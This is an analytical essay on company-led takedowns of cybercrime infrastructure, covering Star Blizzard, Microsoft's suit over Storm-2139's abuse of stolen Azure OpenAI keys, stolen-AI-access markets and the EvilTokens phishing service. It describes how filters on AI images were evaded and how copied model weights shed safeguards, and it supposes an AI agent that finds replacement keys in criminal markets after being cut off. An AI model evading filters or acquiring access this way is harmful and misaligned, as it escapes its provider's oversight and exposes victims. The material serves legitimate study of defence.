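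On 3 October 2024 the federal court in Washington, D.C., unsealed its order to seize 66 domains. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had seized another 41 under a criminal warrant from California. *Justice Department Disrupts Russian Intelligence Spear-Phishing Efforts* describes the operation as coordinated with Microsoft. The department's investigators linked the domains to Center 18, a unit of the FSB, and said the group using them had targeted defence contractors and staff of the State, Defense and Energy departments.

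All 41 domains the government seized ended in .com. Many looked like online pharmacies or hemp shops, and none contained a Microsoft brand, so a trademark claim like the one against Strontium would have been little use. Prosecutors can seize domains as tools of a crime, whether or not they infringe a trademark. Microsoft said that working with the Justice Department let the two seize more of the infrastructure than Microsoft could have alone.

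In December 2023, prosecutors had also charged two men linked to the group, one of them an FSB officer, but its attacks continued.

Microsoft expected Star Blizzard to set up new domains. Help Net Security's *100+ domains seized to stymie Russian Star Blizzard hackers* (2024) reports that the group quickly moves to new domains once someone exposes its current ones. It registers domains through several registrars and hides them behind link-shortening services or legitimate websites that redirect visitors.

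Star Blizzard was apparently still active about seven weeks after an earlier exposure. On 14 August 2024, Access Now and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published a report that described the group's methods but did not involve seizing its domains. By 3 October they were investigating several further cases and believed that the group was behind at least one. Gately (2024), in *Microsoft, DOJ Intercept Russia-Backed Hacker Star Blizzard*, judged that the October takedown was likely to be only a setback.

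Microsoft's aims in October were limited. It wanted to make the group lose time and money shortly before the US presidential election, and to be able to seize new domains through the same court case. In its later list of cases, Microsoft made the larger claim that the action "shielded thousands of targets". This is hard to reconcile with the 82 customers it had identified in about 20 months, and the list does not explain the number.

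### Microsoft as a "Digital Switzerland"

In February 2017, while the Strontium case was still before the court, Microsoft's president Brad Smith gave a speech calling for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty committing governments to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime, much as the Geneva Conventions protect them in war. He also argued that technology companies should together become a "Digital Switzerland", a neutral party that users everywhere could trust.

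States have not adopted such a treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft and other companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a pledge to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses.

Eichensehr (2019), a law professor, tests Smith's comparison in *Digital Switzerlands*. She reads it as claiming both that the companies are the equals of the governments that regulate them and that they are neutral between those governments.

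Several facts support technology companies' claim to equality with states. The companies operate across borders, many have user bases comparable in size to China's population, and some have more money than Switzerland. Denmark has even appointed an ambassador to them. But they have no territory or sovereignty, and most countries do not treat them as fellow states.

The Strontium case shows that domain seizures depend on states. Eichensehr describes an old dispute between scholars who thought the internet could govern itself and others, such as Jack Goldsmith, who argued that governments would rule it through the people and equipment on their territory. Goldsmith's view fits these seizures better, because Microsoft found the domains but could take them only because a judge in Virginia had power over American registries.

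Eichensehr notes that some of the companies' arguments about neutrality resemble the international law of neutrality. Under that law, a neutral state may not favour one side in a conflict, and the parties may not attack it or use its facilities. Companies have at times resisted the US government too, especially after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. Yet they have their headquarters in the United States, and any country where they operate can try to compel them. A Jotwell review of her article calls the comparison plausible enough as a starting point, though it works in some respects and fails in others.

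The record of the lawsuits gives more reason to doubt Microsoft's neutrality. All seven state-linked groups on its list work for Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. Microsoft can reply that it sues whoever attacks its customers, and the list alone does not prove that it has spared anyone. But every case went through an American court, and the one against Star Blizzard ran alongside an American criminal investigation. The Justice Department presented that operation as part of the US National Cybersecurity Strategy. A suit against hackers working for the United States or one of its allies would be much better evidence of neutrality, though an American court might be less receptive to it.

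Microsoft also took a side in the war in Ukraine. When it seized Strontium's seven domains in April 2022, it said it believed the hackers were supporting the Russian invasion, and that it was working closely with the Ukrainian government on defence. That is difficult to reconcile with neutrality between the two states, but a strictly neutral company might have had to leave its Ukrainian customers exposed. Eichensehr had warned three years earlier that neutrality could lead companies to stand by while governments attacked their users.

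Smith gave a simpler account of Microsoft's role in a 2018 interview carried by the radio station KRWG. When the host, David Greene, remarked that protecting democracy sounded like a very lofty goal for a company, Smith answered, "We are in the business every day of protecting our customers." On that view, Microsoft is loyal to its users and may oppose any state that attacks them, which describes its lawsuits better than the comparison with Switzerland does. This account leaves out people who are not customers, though NGO-ISAC's involvement in the Star Blizzard case partly made up for that.

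By 2024 Microsoft was claiming a more public role, arguing that Star Blizzard had violated standards of state behaviour online that all UN members had accepted, and that Microsoft's own action showed a commitment to enforcing them. Eichensehr asks whether companies that take on public tasks should also owe the public what governments owe it, such as openness and fair procedure. Users did not elect these companies and can only stop using their services, often with considerable inconvenience. The lawsuits provide some openness and fair procedure, because a judge has to approve the seizures and the court papers eventually become public.

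The companies' reputation for neutrality also helps them get cooperation abroad. Microsoft often needs foreign registries or hosting companies to help voluntarily, and the Conficker coalition found that American leadership could make such help politically difficult. A registry in a country on poor terms with the United States has little reason to treat a request from Microsoft as neutral if the US government announces its own seizures the same day.

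## Storm-2139 and the abuse of Azure OpenAI

In December 2024 Microsoft sued over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, in the Virginia court that had heard the Waledac and Strontium cases. The service lets businesses build OpenAI's models into their own software while the models run in Microsoft's data centres. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 (FizzDogg in its list of cases) allegedly used customers' stolen keys to make thousands of abusive images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities. Microsoft describes the suit as its first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content.

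Nearly all public information about the group comes from Microsoft. The fullest account is Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), which contains allegations, not a court's findings.

### The stolen keys

On a Friday in July 2024, Phillip Misner, who runs Microsoft's team for AI incidents, learned that somebody was using a customer's API key to create sexualized images of celebrities. The date was probably 26 July, the earliest in the complaint. His team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and Microsoft began a company-wide response.

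An Azure key is a string of 52 random characters, which nobody could guess. But programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves search public code for them.

Microsoft has given slightly different accounts of the theft. In its complaint, it said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, and alleged "systematic API Key theft" from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In public, it said the customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform. Both accounts could be true if they describe different keys. Microsoft also bears some responsibility, because a key is the default way to sign in to most Azure services, although it advises customers to use a stronger method for live systems.

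Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys and gave the affected customers new ones. Closing the accounts, as AI developers often do in response to abuse, would have been the wrong remedy because the accounts belonged to the victims.

### Creators, providers and users

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group's members into three kinds. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images.

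A user typed a description of a picture into a simple program. The program sent the request to an intermediary server, which passed it to Microsoft with credentials stolen from a customer and then returned the picture. The user needed no key or programming skill, and the cost came out of the customer's balance. The group's system also saved the pictures on a rented Amazon server in Virginia.

Microsoft's service checks both requests and finished images for sexual, violent and hateful content. The company's investigators say users entered thousands of prompts meant to defeat these checks. Microsoft says it has since dealt with the methods they used.

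According to the complaint, one member in Hong Kong also adapted the intermediary software for Google's cloud and had what appeared to be stolen Google credentials. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Most of this business could keep running even if Microsoft replaced every stolen Azure key, which is a good reason to target the group's infrastructure as well.

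### The case in Virginia

Microsoft filed its first complaint under seal on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It sued ten John Does. As in earlier cases, the court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized aitism.net, a website in the group's network. The papers became public on 10 January 2025.

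Microsoft argued that the court had jurisdiction over people abroad partly because the group used .org and .net domains, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia. This argument is very broad, since it would apply to almost anyone in the world with such a domain. The server in Virginia is a stronger connection, because the group's own software sent the images there. Microsoft also relied on a federal rule that lets a court consider foreign defendants' ties to the United States as a whole when they have too few ties to any one state. Here, those ties included the group's use of Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare services.

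Microsoft amended the complaint on 27 February 2025. The amended version has seven claims, two of them under different parts of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works.

| Claim | What the law forbids | Fact that Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unauthorized access that causes damage and loss | Members entered Azure OpenAI's computers with stolen keys, and months of investigation cost far more than the $5,000 minimum |
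| DMCA, circumvention | Getting past a lock on a copyrighted work | Stolen keys and imitation requests opened Azure software that Microsoft had written and locked |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying tools made mainly for that purpose | Members distributed the program and offered the intermediary service |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Misleading people about who made or approved a product | Images carried hidden data that named Microsoft as their source |
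| Racketeering law (RICO) | Running a group through a pattern of crimes | Members worked together and repeatedly used stolen keys to commit wire fraud and access device fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | Harmful interference with movable property | Unauthorized use burdened Microsoft's computers and cost it time and money |
| Tortious interference | Deliberately disrupting another party's contracts | Members used up balances that Microsoft's customers had paid for |

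The computer fraud claim is the most straightforward, because only customers with valid credentials may use the service. The two DMCA claims don't depend on copying, unlike the copyright claim against Trickbot, whose developers had allegedly copied Microsoft's code. Microsoft argues that the login protects its software and that using a stolen key circumvents that protection.

The DMCA claims also allow damages without proof of actual loss. Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million for each of the two claims. Under racketeering law, a court can triple the damages. Judging by its earlier suits against botnet operators, Microsoft is unlikely to collect such sums.

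The trademark claim looks weaker. The hidden data is a label that Microsoft attaches to AI images to show where they came from, and here it was accurate. Microsoft argues that people might still think the company was connected with the images or had approved them. The group's system could also replace the label with its own, and an image without Microsoft's name would not support the claim.

Racketeering law let Microsoft treat the toolmakers and some of their customers as one organization. This mattered most for the defendant in Hong Kong, whose software targeted Google's cloud. Microsoft brought only the trafficking and racketeering claims against this person, whom it did not accuse of entering its computers. Microsoft excluded three users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, from the alleged organization because they did not appear to have made prohibited images. They still face claims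 for using the service without permission.

Microsoft quotes its terms of use at length but does not sue for breach of contract, presumably because the defendants had broken in using other people's accounts. Its claims are also not based on harm to the people in the images, who would get nothing if Microsoft won damages. Microsoft says it has told known victims about the images and the lawsuit.

The complaint contains slips. Microsoft asks for a permanent order covering "atism.net", without the first i, and the placeholder "DATE" remains beside one of the dates. Neither slip affects the main allegations, but the correct spelling of a domain matters in an order to a registry. An opponent would probably have pointed out both slips, but none was in court when Microsoft applied for the first order.

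### What the seized website gave Microsoft

Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* in January 2025 that Microsoft's DCU hoped to use the website to collect evidence about the people behind the service, find out how they made money, and disrupt any further infrastructure it discovered.

Microsoft later reported that the seizure had effectively disrupted the group's ability to run its service, but it gave no before-and-after figures for users or traffic. The effect on the members is better documented. They discussed the lawsuit on channels that Microsoft was watching and tried to work out who the John Does were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers.

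Others wrote to the lawyers and blamed one another. An email dated 11 January, the day after the papers became public, accused one member of using and selling Azure access. Another email claimed that an intermediary server had more than 3,500 users and that the people behind it might have stolen millions from Azure. Both figures are unverified and come from an anonymous informant with a grudge and reasons to exaggerate.

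Microsoft says these tips helped it name defendants. Maurice Mason, a DCU investigator, said the members "started giving up information on each other". Anonymous users on a message board also discussed the supposed real name of one member and linked to a LinkedIn profile. Such information can lead to the wrong person. Microsoft says it identified the defendants through investigation and discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the identifications.

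Members of Storm-2139 reacted differently from the defendants in cases against state-linked hackers, who usually stayed silent and bought new domains. They talked on message boards, and several used aliases that outsiders could connect to real people, so publicity threatened them more than it would threaten an officer of Russian military intelligence.

Microsoft claimed that its legal action could have "a powerful deterrent impact" on the members. The messages it published show members alarmed and quarrelling over a few weeks, but not that anyone gave up. The suit led to the seizure of the website and produced much of the evidence, but it did not end the abuse of the stolen Azure keys, which by Microsoft's account had stopped in September 2024, three months before the lawsuit.

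### The defendants and the police

In the amended complaint, Microsoft named four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also accused a fifth person, apparently in Austria, without naming them. It still listed the users as John Does.

Microsoft also said it had identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications with a possible parallel criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* refers to pending criminal investigations, but Microsoft wrote only of "potential" ones.

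In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. In May it said its investigators were referring other people for criminal charges. A referral gives the police evidence but does not oblige them to open a case.

There is no sign of a criminal result. The July 2026 version of Microsoft's list of cases mentions the court order against the group but no judgment or arrest. The same list reports arrests over RaccoonO365 and prison sentences over Fake ONNX, a case that began only a month before this one. Microsoft has an interest in publicizing arrests, so the omission suggests that there had been none, or none that it could announce. The list is less reliable on civil judgments. Its entry on Thallium omits the 2021 judgment, so Microsoft may also have obtained a default judgment against Storm-2139 without adding it.

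Naming the defendants may have slowed the civil case, because once Microsoft finds a defendant's address, it may have to send the court papers through the authorities in the defendant's country. In the Zeus case, the defendants were anonymous and Microsoft could notify them by email.

The prospects for a criminal case vary by country. British police could investigate the defendant in Britain under British law, without extradition. American prosecutors could charge the two people in the United States. Iran is much less likely to help an American company or prosecutor. Even in Britain and the United States, the police would have to decide that the case deserved their time.

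### Why cancelling the keys worked

Microsoft alleges that the group would have kept using the stolen credentials after September 2024 if Microsoft had not cancelled and replaced them. This supports its argument that the defendants remained a threat, but it is also technically plausible. The model ran only on Microsoft's servers, which reject a cancelled key wherever the request comes from. Microsoft did not need help from a court, a registry or another state to cut off access with those keys.

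Even so, this took time. According to the complaint, the group sent fraudulent communications between 26 July and 17 September 2024, a period of 53 days. Cancelling one key left the others working, and Microsoft first had to find out which keys thieves were using.

The case would have been very different if someone had copied the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the company that made it.

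| Safeguard | Model on Microsoft's servers | Copied weights on someone else's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Control of access | Microsoft can cancel a key | The operator needs no key |
| Filters | Microsoft can check requests and images and improve the filters for everyone at once | The operator can leave the filters out, because they are separate programs |
| Records | Microsoft normally keeps requests and images for up to 30 days | Only the operator has records, if anyone does |
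| Labels on images | Microsoft's service adds them | The operator can omit them |
| Limits from training | Present | Present at first, but the operator can retrain the model |

The limits from training are the only safeguard in the table that would remain in a copy of the model's files. For example, OpenAI says it removed the most explicit pictures from its image model's training data, so a copy would start out with the same gap, though additional training could fill it.

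A company could still act against people who sold access to a copied model. It could seize their website, as Microsoft did here, and ask hosting firms to delete copies from their machines. It might also sue for theft of trade secrets. A copyright claim would be less certain, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. These measures would affect only the copies the company found, and anyone with a remaining copy could make more.

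The largest models need specialized computers that most people rent from cloud companies, so those companies could stop many copies by closing accounts. Many smaller models run on a good home computer, which those companies can't shut off. As with Conficker, defenders would face a large number of machines in many countries, but they would have no domain name to take over that would cut the machines off from an operator.

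In an AI outbreak, cancelling its key would stop an agent that relied on a hosted model, but only until it got another.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Criminals continued to sell stolen access to AI systems after Microsoft's lawsuit. Security companies call this practice LLMjacking, short for the hijacking of large language models. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a later campaign in which criminals looked for poorly protected AI systems, tested access to them, and resold it. The company calls this the first publicly documented campaign of its kind to target exposed systems at scale with "complete commercial monetization". The business model was older, since members of Storm-2139 had allegedly resold access in 2024.

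Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes the same three steps. It names a marketplace, silver.inc, that sold access through Telegram and Discord and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. It warns that buyers may get more than use of a model, because some companies connect their AI systems to internal files and databases, and an intruder who takes over the connecting server may be able to reach those too.

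Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by the security research team Unit 42 that criminals feed stolen keys into unauthorized resale services within minutes of obtaining them. One victim ran up nearly $1 million in charges before it contained the misuse. A provider can cancel a key just as quickly, but only after it or the customer notices something wrong.

Criminals can also take over a user's open session. After a login, a website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Malware on the user's computer can copy the token, and a thief can then use it to get in without entering a password or a second login code. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses stolen data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, and Okta found thousands of session tokens that still worked.

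All these companies sell security products and benefit when customers worry about theft. None of their figures covers the whole market or compares it before and after Microsoft's suit, so they cannot show whether the suit reduced the trade. They do show that the trade continued for at least a year and a half after the suit. An AI agent that lost its key could look for a replacement in the same places criminals do, and providers would have to detect and cancel each new key.

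## Repeated takedowns by company coalitions, from Glupteba to EvilTokens

Storm-2139 was one seller in a market where criminals can buy nearly everything they need for fraud, from malware and fake sign-in pages to servers and accounts. When a takedown removes one seller, its customers can go to another, and the seller can reopen under a new domain. Companies have responded by acting more often, usually with other firms and the police.

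Microsoft brought 23 civil cases against cybercrime infrastructure between February 2010 and July 2021, about two a year. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* counts the January 2026 action against RedVDS as the 35th. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) counts the action against EvilTokens that September as the 40th. If the counts are comparable, Microsoft went from about two cases a year to five in eight months. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit*, an index of announcements, lists a further operation in October.

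### Glupteba

Google's 2021 action against the Glupteba botnet showed the limits of a single takedown. Google announced the action on 7 December and estimated that the botnet included about a million Windows computers. The operators used these machines to steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency and relay other criminals' traffic. Google closed 1,183 Google accounts, 908 cloud projects and 870 advertising accounts linked to the botnet, and deleted about 63 million Google Docs files that had helped spread it. Cloudflare and other providers took down control servers or put warning pages in front of the domains.

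Google warned at the time that the operators would probably try to regain control, because they had a backup that no company could switch off. The backup used the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of all Bitcoin payments, which thousands of computers around the world keep copies of. A payment can carry a short text. If an infected computer lost its control server, it looked for payments from certain Bitcoin addresses listed in the malware. It then decrypted the text attached to the latest payment, using a key also stored in the malware, and got the domain name of a new server.

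Defenders who extracted the key could also read these messages, but they learned each new Glupteba domain name at the same moment as the infected machines, and nobody could delete the message afterwards. By contrast, researchers had been able to calculate Conficker's domain names weeks ahead.

Google also sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, and 15 unnamed people in federal court in New York. The two men hired an American lawyer to fight the suit, which defendants in Microsoft's cases almost never do. According to Krebs on Security, they later offered to hand over the private keys to the Bitcoin addresses if Google paid each of them $1 million, plus $110,000 for their lawyer. Google refused, although the keys would have let it publish a new address and send the infected machines to a sinkhole.

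In November 2022 Judge Denise Cote found that the men had misled the court and withheld evidence. She ordered them and their lawyer to pay Google's legal fees and, as a sanction, entered a default judgment for Google. As a result, Google's evidence was never tested at trial, even though the defendants had appeared in court.

Google said that the number of infected computers had fallen by 78%. The security company Nozomi Networks searched the blockchain for Glupteba's messages and reported in December 2022 that a new campaign had begun that June, before the judgment. The operators were using ten times as many Tor hidden services as in 2021. Tor conceals where these servers are, and no registry issues their names, so a court has no registry to order to act. Both findings can be true, because a much smaller botnet can still be rebuilding. In 2024 Unit 42 described large Glupteba campaigns from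 2023 and a new component that started before Windows did, which made the malware harder to remove.

### Lumma Stealer

The coalition against Lumma Stealer in May 2025 was larger and included police forces from the start. Lumma was malware that hundreds of criminals rented to steal passwords, financial data and cryptocurrency wallets. Microsoft counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers between March and May 2025.

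The operators kept replacing their control domains. ESET, one of the partners, had recorded 3,353 of them between June 2024 and the start of May 2025, an average of about 74 new ones a week. Blocking a few at a time would have achieved little, so the partners tried to take all the current ones at once.

A federal court in Georgia authorized Microsoft's part, and the operation seized about 2,300 domains by the company's count. The US Justice Department seized the sites where customers logged in to manage their stolen data. Europol's cybercrime centre and the non-profit Japan Cybercrime Control Center (JC3) helped with infrastructure in their regions, and several registries cooperated. More than 1,300 domains were redirected to Microsoft's sinkholes. Cloudflare put a warning page in front of other domains, but the malware got past it at first, so Cloudflare had to add a check that only a human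 visitor could pass.

Lumma also had backup addresses hidden in Telegram channels and in user profiles on the games platform Steam. A company can delete these, unlike a message on the blockchain.

Lumma recovered within weeks. According to the security company Check Point, Lumma's developer wrote on a criminal forum that the authorities had broken into the main server and erased it, but could not seize it because of its location. Trend Micro, which Microsoft does not list as a partner, found that the number of its customers' accounts Lumma targeted dropped in May and was close to its usual level again in June and July. The operators had moved much of their infrastructure from Cloudflare to other providers, including a Russian one.

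The larger decline came later, at least partly because unknown people published the names and personal details of alleged members of the group in the autumn of 2025. Trend Micro saw Lumma's activity fall and its customers move to rival products, chiefly Vidar and StealC. ESET recorded 86% fewer detections in the second half of 2025 than in the first, but that figure covers both the takedown and the exposure, and their effects cannot be separated. In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that Lumma was spreading again.

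Seizing 2,300 domains therefore reduced activity for roughly a month. The seizure may also have hurt the group's reputation with customers before its members were exposed, though neither set of measurements can show that.

### Notices instead of lawsuits

Microsoft has since added Lumma to Statutory Automated Disruption, its program of copyright notices. In an interview on Microsoft's website, Boscovich of the DCU traces the idea to *Google v. Oracle*, in which he says American courts ruled in 2021 that application programming interfaces (APIs) are copyrightable. An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Microsoft started taking malware apart to look for its own APIs, and very often found them. The terms of use for those APIs contain copyright rules, so Microsoft treats using the APIs in malware as a violation.

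Boscovich's reading of the case is generous, because the US Supreme Court only assumed, for the sake of argument, that Oracle's code was copyrightable. It decided in 2021 that Google's copying was fair use and therefore lawful. An appeals court had held in 2014 that such code could be copyrighted, which gives Microsoft an arguable case. Microsoft's theory is much the same as the one behind the copyright claim against Trickbot, and no court has ruled on it in a contested malware case.

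The notices rely on the part of the DMCA that film studios use against pirated copies, which is different from the part used in the claims against Storm-2139. The sender has to identify the protected work and the location of the infringing material, state a good-faith belief that the use is not permitted, and declare under penalty of perjury that it is authorized to act for the copyright owner. A host that promptly removes the material is protected from damages for its customer's infringement.

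According to Boscovich, the penalties are so high that providers "have to take down the malware immediately." The law does not order removal, but a host that ignores the notice loses its protection and risks a lawsuit. This gives an ordinary American company a strong incentive to comply, but a bulletproof host only a weak one.

In Microsoft's description of this process, investigators identify Microsoft code in a malware sample, and a provider receives a notice about the server behind it. Microsoft has not disclosed how the program matches later samples to servers, or whether a person checks each notice before it goes out.

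Outside the United States, the program depends more on persuasion. Boscovich says the DMCA cannot compel foreign companies, so Microsoft shares its notices with foreign registries and with security firms, many of which treat copyright violation as a breach of contract. The program also uses similar foreign laws, which Microsoft does not name.

Microsoft has not published an error rate for the program or the number of notices sent, refused or withdrawn. The nearest comparison comes from ordinary copyright enforcement. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million automated removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4% were of doubtful validity for other reasons.

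Microsoft's error rate could be lower, because a malware sample is easier to recognize than a song title in a web address. But its notices could still affect innocent customers if a criminal's server shares an IP address with other websites, or if the hosting company has reassigned the address by the time the notice arrives.

A customer who thinks a notice is wrong can object, and the host then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the sender goes to court. To object, the customer has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of an American court, which a malware operator is unlikely to do. An innocent business could object, but it might be offline for two weeks or more while it waited.

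The best figures on this kind of repeated enforcement concern Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program for testing a company's defences. Criminals use unlicensed copies of it. In April 2023, Microsoft got a court order against these copies with Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, and Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share information about attacks. Microsoft has continued to act against new servers since then, through the notice program and a court monitor.

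In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years. By then, servers in the United States stayed up for less than a week after detection, and servers worldwide for less than two weeks. Fortra was a plaintiff and made the count itself.

Police also contributed to that decline. In June 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation in which participants reported 690 addresses to providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week the providers had taken down 593 of them (86%), a high rate given that most of the requests had no court order behind them.

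### RedVDS and the first British order

In January 2026, Microsoft brought its first major civil action outside the United States, against RedVDS, a service that rented out virtual Windows computers for as little as $24 a month. Its customer dashboard offered a loyalty program and referral bonuses. Criminals used the computers to send phishing emails and carry out business email compromise, a fraud in which someone impersonates a boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

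Microsoft (2026) reports that RedVDS customers often combined the service with AI tools that helped them find valuable targets, and in hundreds of cases also used face-swapping, video manipulation or cloned voices. The American pharmaceutical company H2-Pharma lost $7.3 million. Microsoft's estimates of total US losses vary by date. Computer Weekly gives more than $40 million, while Microsoft's later list of cases gives about $70 million in reported losses since March 2025.

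Microsoft needed a British court because a British company hosted RedVDS's infrastructure. Microsoft also sued in Florida, but an order from there could not bind that company. In the 2013 ZeroAccess case, a Texas court could likewise only ask European hosts for help. RedVDS also had well over 7,500 victims in Britain, according to Computer Weekly. The orders let Microsoft seize the two domains used for the marketplace and the customer portal.

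The case shows that a company can get around the limits of one court's power by suing in another country, at least where the courts are reliable and the host obeys them. The company has to repeat the work under each country's law. Suing abroad would gain Microsoft little against a host in a country whose courts would not help an American company.

Other parts of the operation required police powers. Frankfurt prosecutors who specialize in internet crime took part, as did the Brandenburg criminal police and Europol's cybercrime centre. According to *Inside Microsoft’s Cybercrime Unit* (2026), a personal blog and a weak source on this point, German authorities seized the server behind the service, while Europol helped target the wider server network and the payment systems that RedVDS's customers used.

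Police acting under criminal law can search homes, arrest suspects and seize servers. They can also search a seized server for customer records and use them as evidence against people in other cases. A civil plaintiff normally gets the domain switched off and has to ask for records through the court. Europol cannot make arrests either, but it coordinates national forces and passes information between them, which matters when a service's servers, payments and customers are in different countries.

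In March 2026 Microsoft and its partners seized 330 domains in an action against Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service whose users often also rented RedVDS computers. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) argues that disrupting one component "can have cascading effects across the cybercrime economy." That is plausible, but Tycoon 2FA's users were evidently still operating two months after RedVDS shut down.

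### Amadey and StealC

In June 2026, Microsoft made the argument about connected services in court. Amadey gives criminals access to a computer, and StealC, one of the products Lumma's customers had moved to, steals the passwords on it. Different developers made the two programs, but Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* reports that investigators who analysed them with AI tools, including Copilot, found that both relied on the same infrastructure.

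Microsoft then sued the developers and their helpers together under RICO, the racketeering law, as members of one conspiracy. It disrupted more than 200 control servers. Europol and the German, Dutch and Danish police were already investigating StealC, and ESET, IBM and several other firms contributed data. By the time of the announcement, Microsoft had identified more than 18,000 victims' computers and cut them off from the criminals. It linked the two programs to over 140,000 infections in the first half of May alone, so the computers it had cut off may have been a small part of the total.

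RICO saves Microsoft from building a separate case for each tool, but a conspiracy requires some kind of agreement, and Microsoft itself writes that the people behind such tools "may never interact directly." Renting the same servers does not prove that two developers were working together. Microsoft may have better evidence of an agreement in its court papers.

### EvilTokens

EvilTokens went on sale on Telegram in February 2026 and lasted about seven months. It took over email accounts without stealing passwords, through a sign-in method that Microsoft provides for televisions, printers and other devices without a proper keyboard. The device displays a short code, which its owner types into a Microsoft website on another device to approve the sign-in.

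A criminal using EvilTokens started this process for their own device and got a genuine code from Microsoft. The victim received an email about an invoice or a shared file, with a link to a page that showed the code and asked them to enter it on Microsoft's real sign-in page. When the victim did so and confirmed with a second factor, Microsoft gave the criminal's device an access token. Changing the password did not necessarily end this access, because someone also had to cancel the token.

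A chatbot then read the inbox. It could find conversations about payments, identify who could approve them and draft a message posing as someone the victim trusted. Steven Masada, who heads the DCU, said it helped criminals decide whom to target and whom to impersonate. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* that about 1,000 criminals used the service, and that Microsoft linked it to over 12,000 compromised inboxes at more than 10,000 organizations.

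SpyCloud, a partner firm that tracks stolen data, found a comparable number of compromised accounts, nearly 8,700 in 79 countries, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes*.

The losses from EvilTokens are much less certain. Microsoft could link it to 13 complaints made to the FBI, with losses of about $1.7 million. The company calls this estimate conservative because many victims never report fraud.

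On 15 September 2026, a federal court in Virginia authorized Microsoft and Health-ISAC to act against EvilTokens. They and their partners seized 50 websites used by the service and disabled other domains that supported it. Kapko reports more than 175 of these supporting domains, while Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* reports more than 150. The partners contributed in very different ways, and some of their contributions are much better documented in public sources than others.

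Cloudflare probably did the most technical work after Microsoft. ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* reports that Cloudflare identified all of the service's domains and hundreds of Cloudflare accounts belonging to EvilTokens' customers. It blocked hundreds of domains and stopped scripts that the criminals were running on its network. Where nobody could legally seize a site, Cloudflare showed visitors a warning page, which it could do for any site whose traffic passed through its network.

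Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million that the operators of EvilTokens received between October 2025 and June 2026, in more than 1,000 deposits from over 700 addresses. Because the payments were on Tron, a public blockchain, Coinbase could study them without a court order or a request to a foreign bank. The public record helped to expose the operators, whereas Glupteba's operators had used Bitcoin's public record to survive a takedown. The earliest payments came four months before the service's reported launch, which suggests that the operators were already selling something.

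*Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind ‘EvilTokens’* (Roberts, 2026) describes months of joint investigation by the two companies. According to Coinbase, at the time of the takedown the operators were working on tools to attack Gmail and Okta accounts.

OpenAI's role is unclear. A Microsoft spokesperson told Greig that EvilTokens used several AI models and that OpenAI had been an important partner, but declined to name the other AI platforms the service had used. OpenAI could have searched its records for the operators' accounts and closed them, though none of the announcements says that it did.

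The same applies to Railway, a cloud hosting company. In The CyberWire's *Eviltokens*, a podcast with the security firm Huntress, Jamie Levy explains that the stolen tokens passed through Railway's service. Help Net Security lists Railway among the partners in the takedown. It is not publicly known what Railway did to help, or how long the criminals had been using its machines before it acted.

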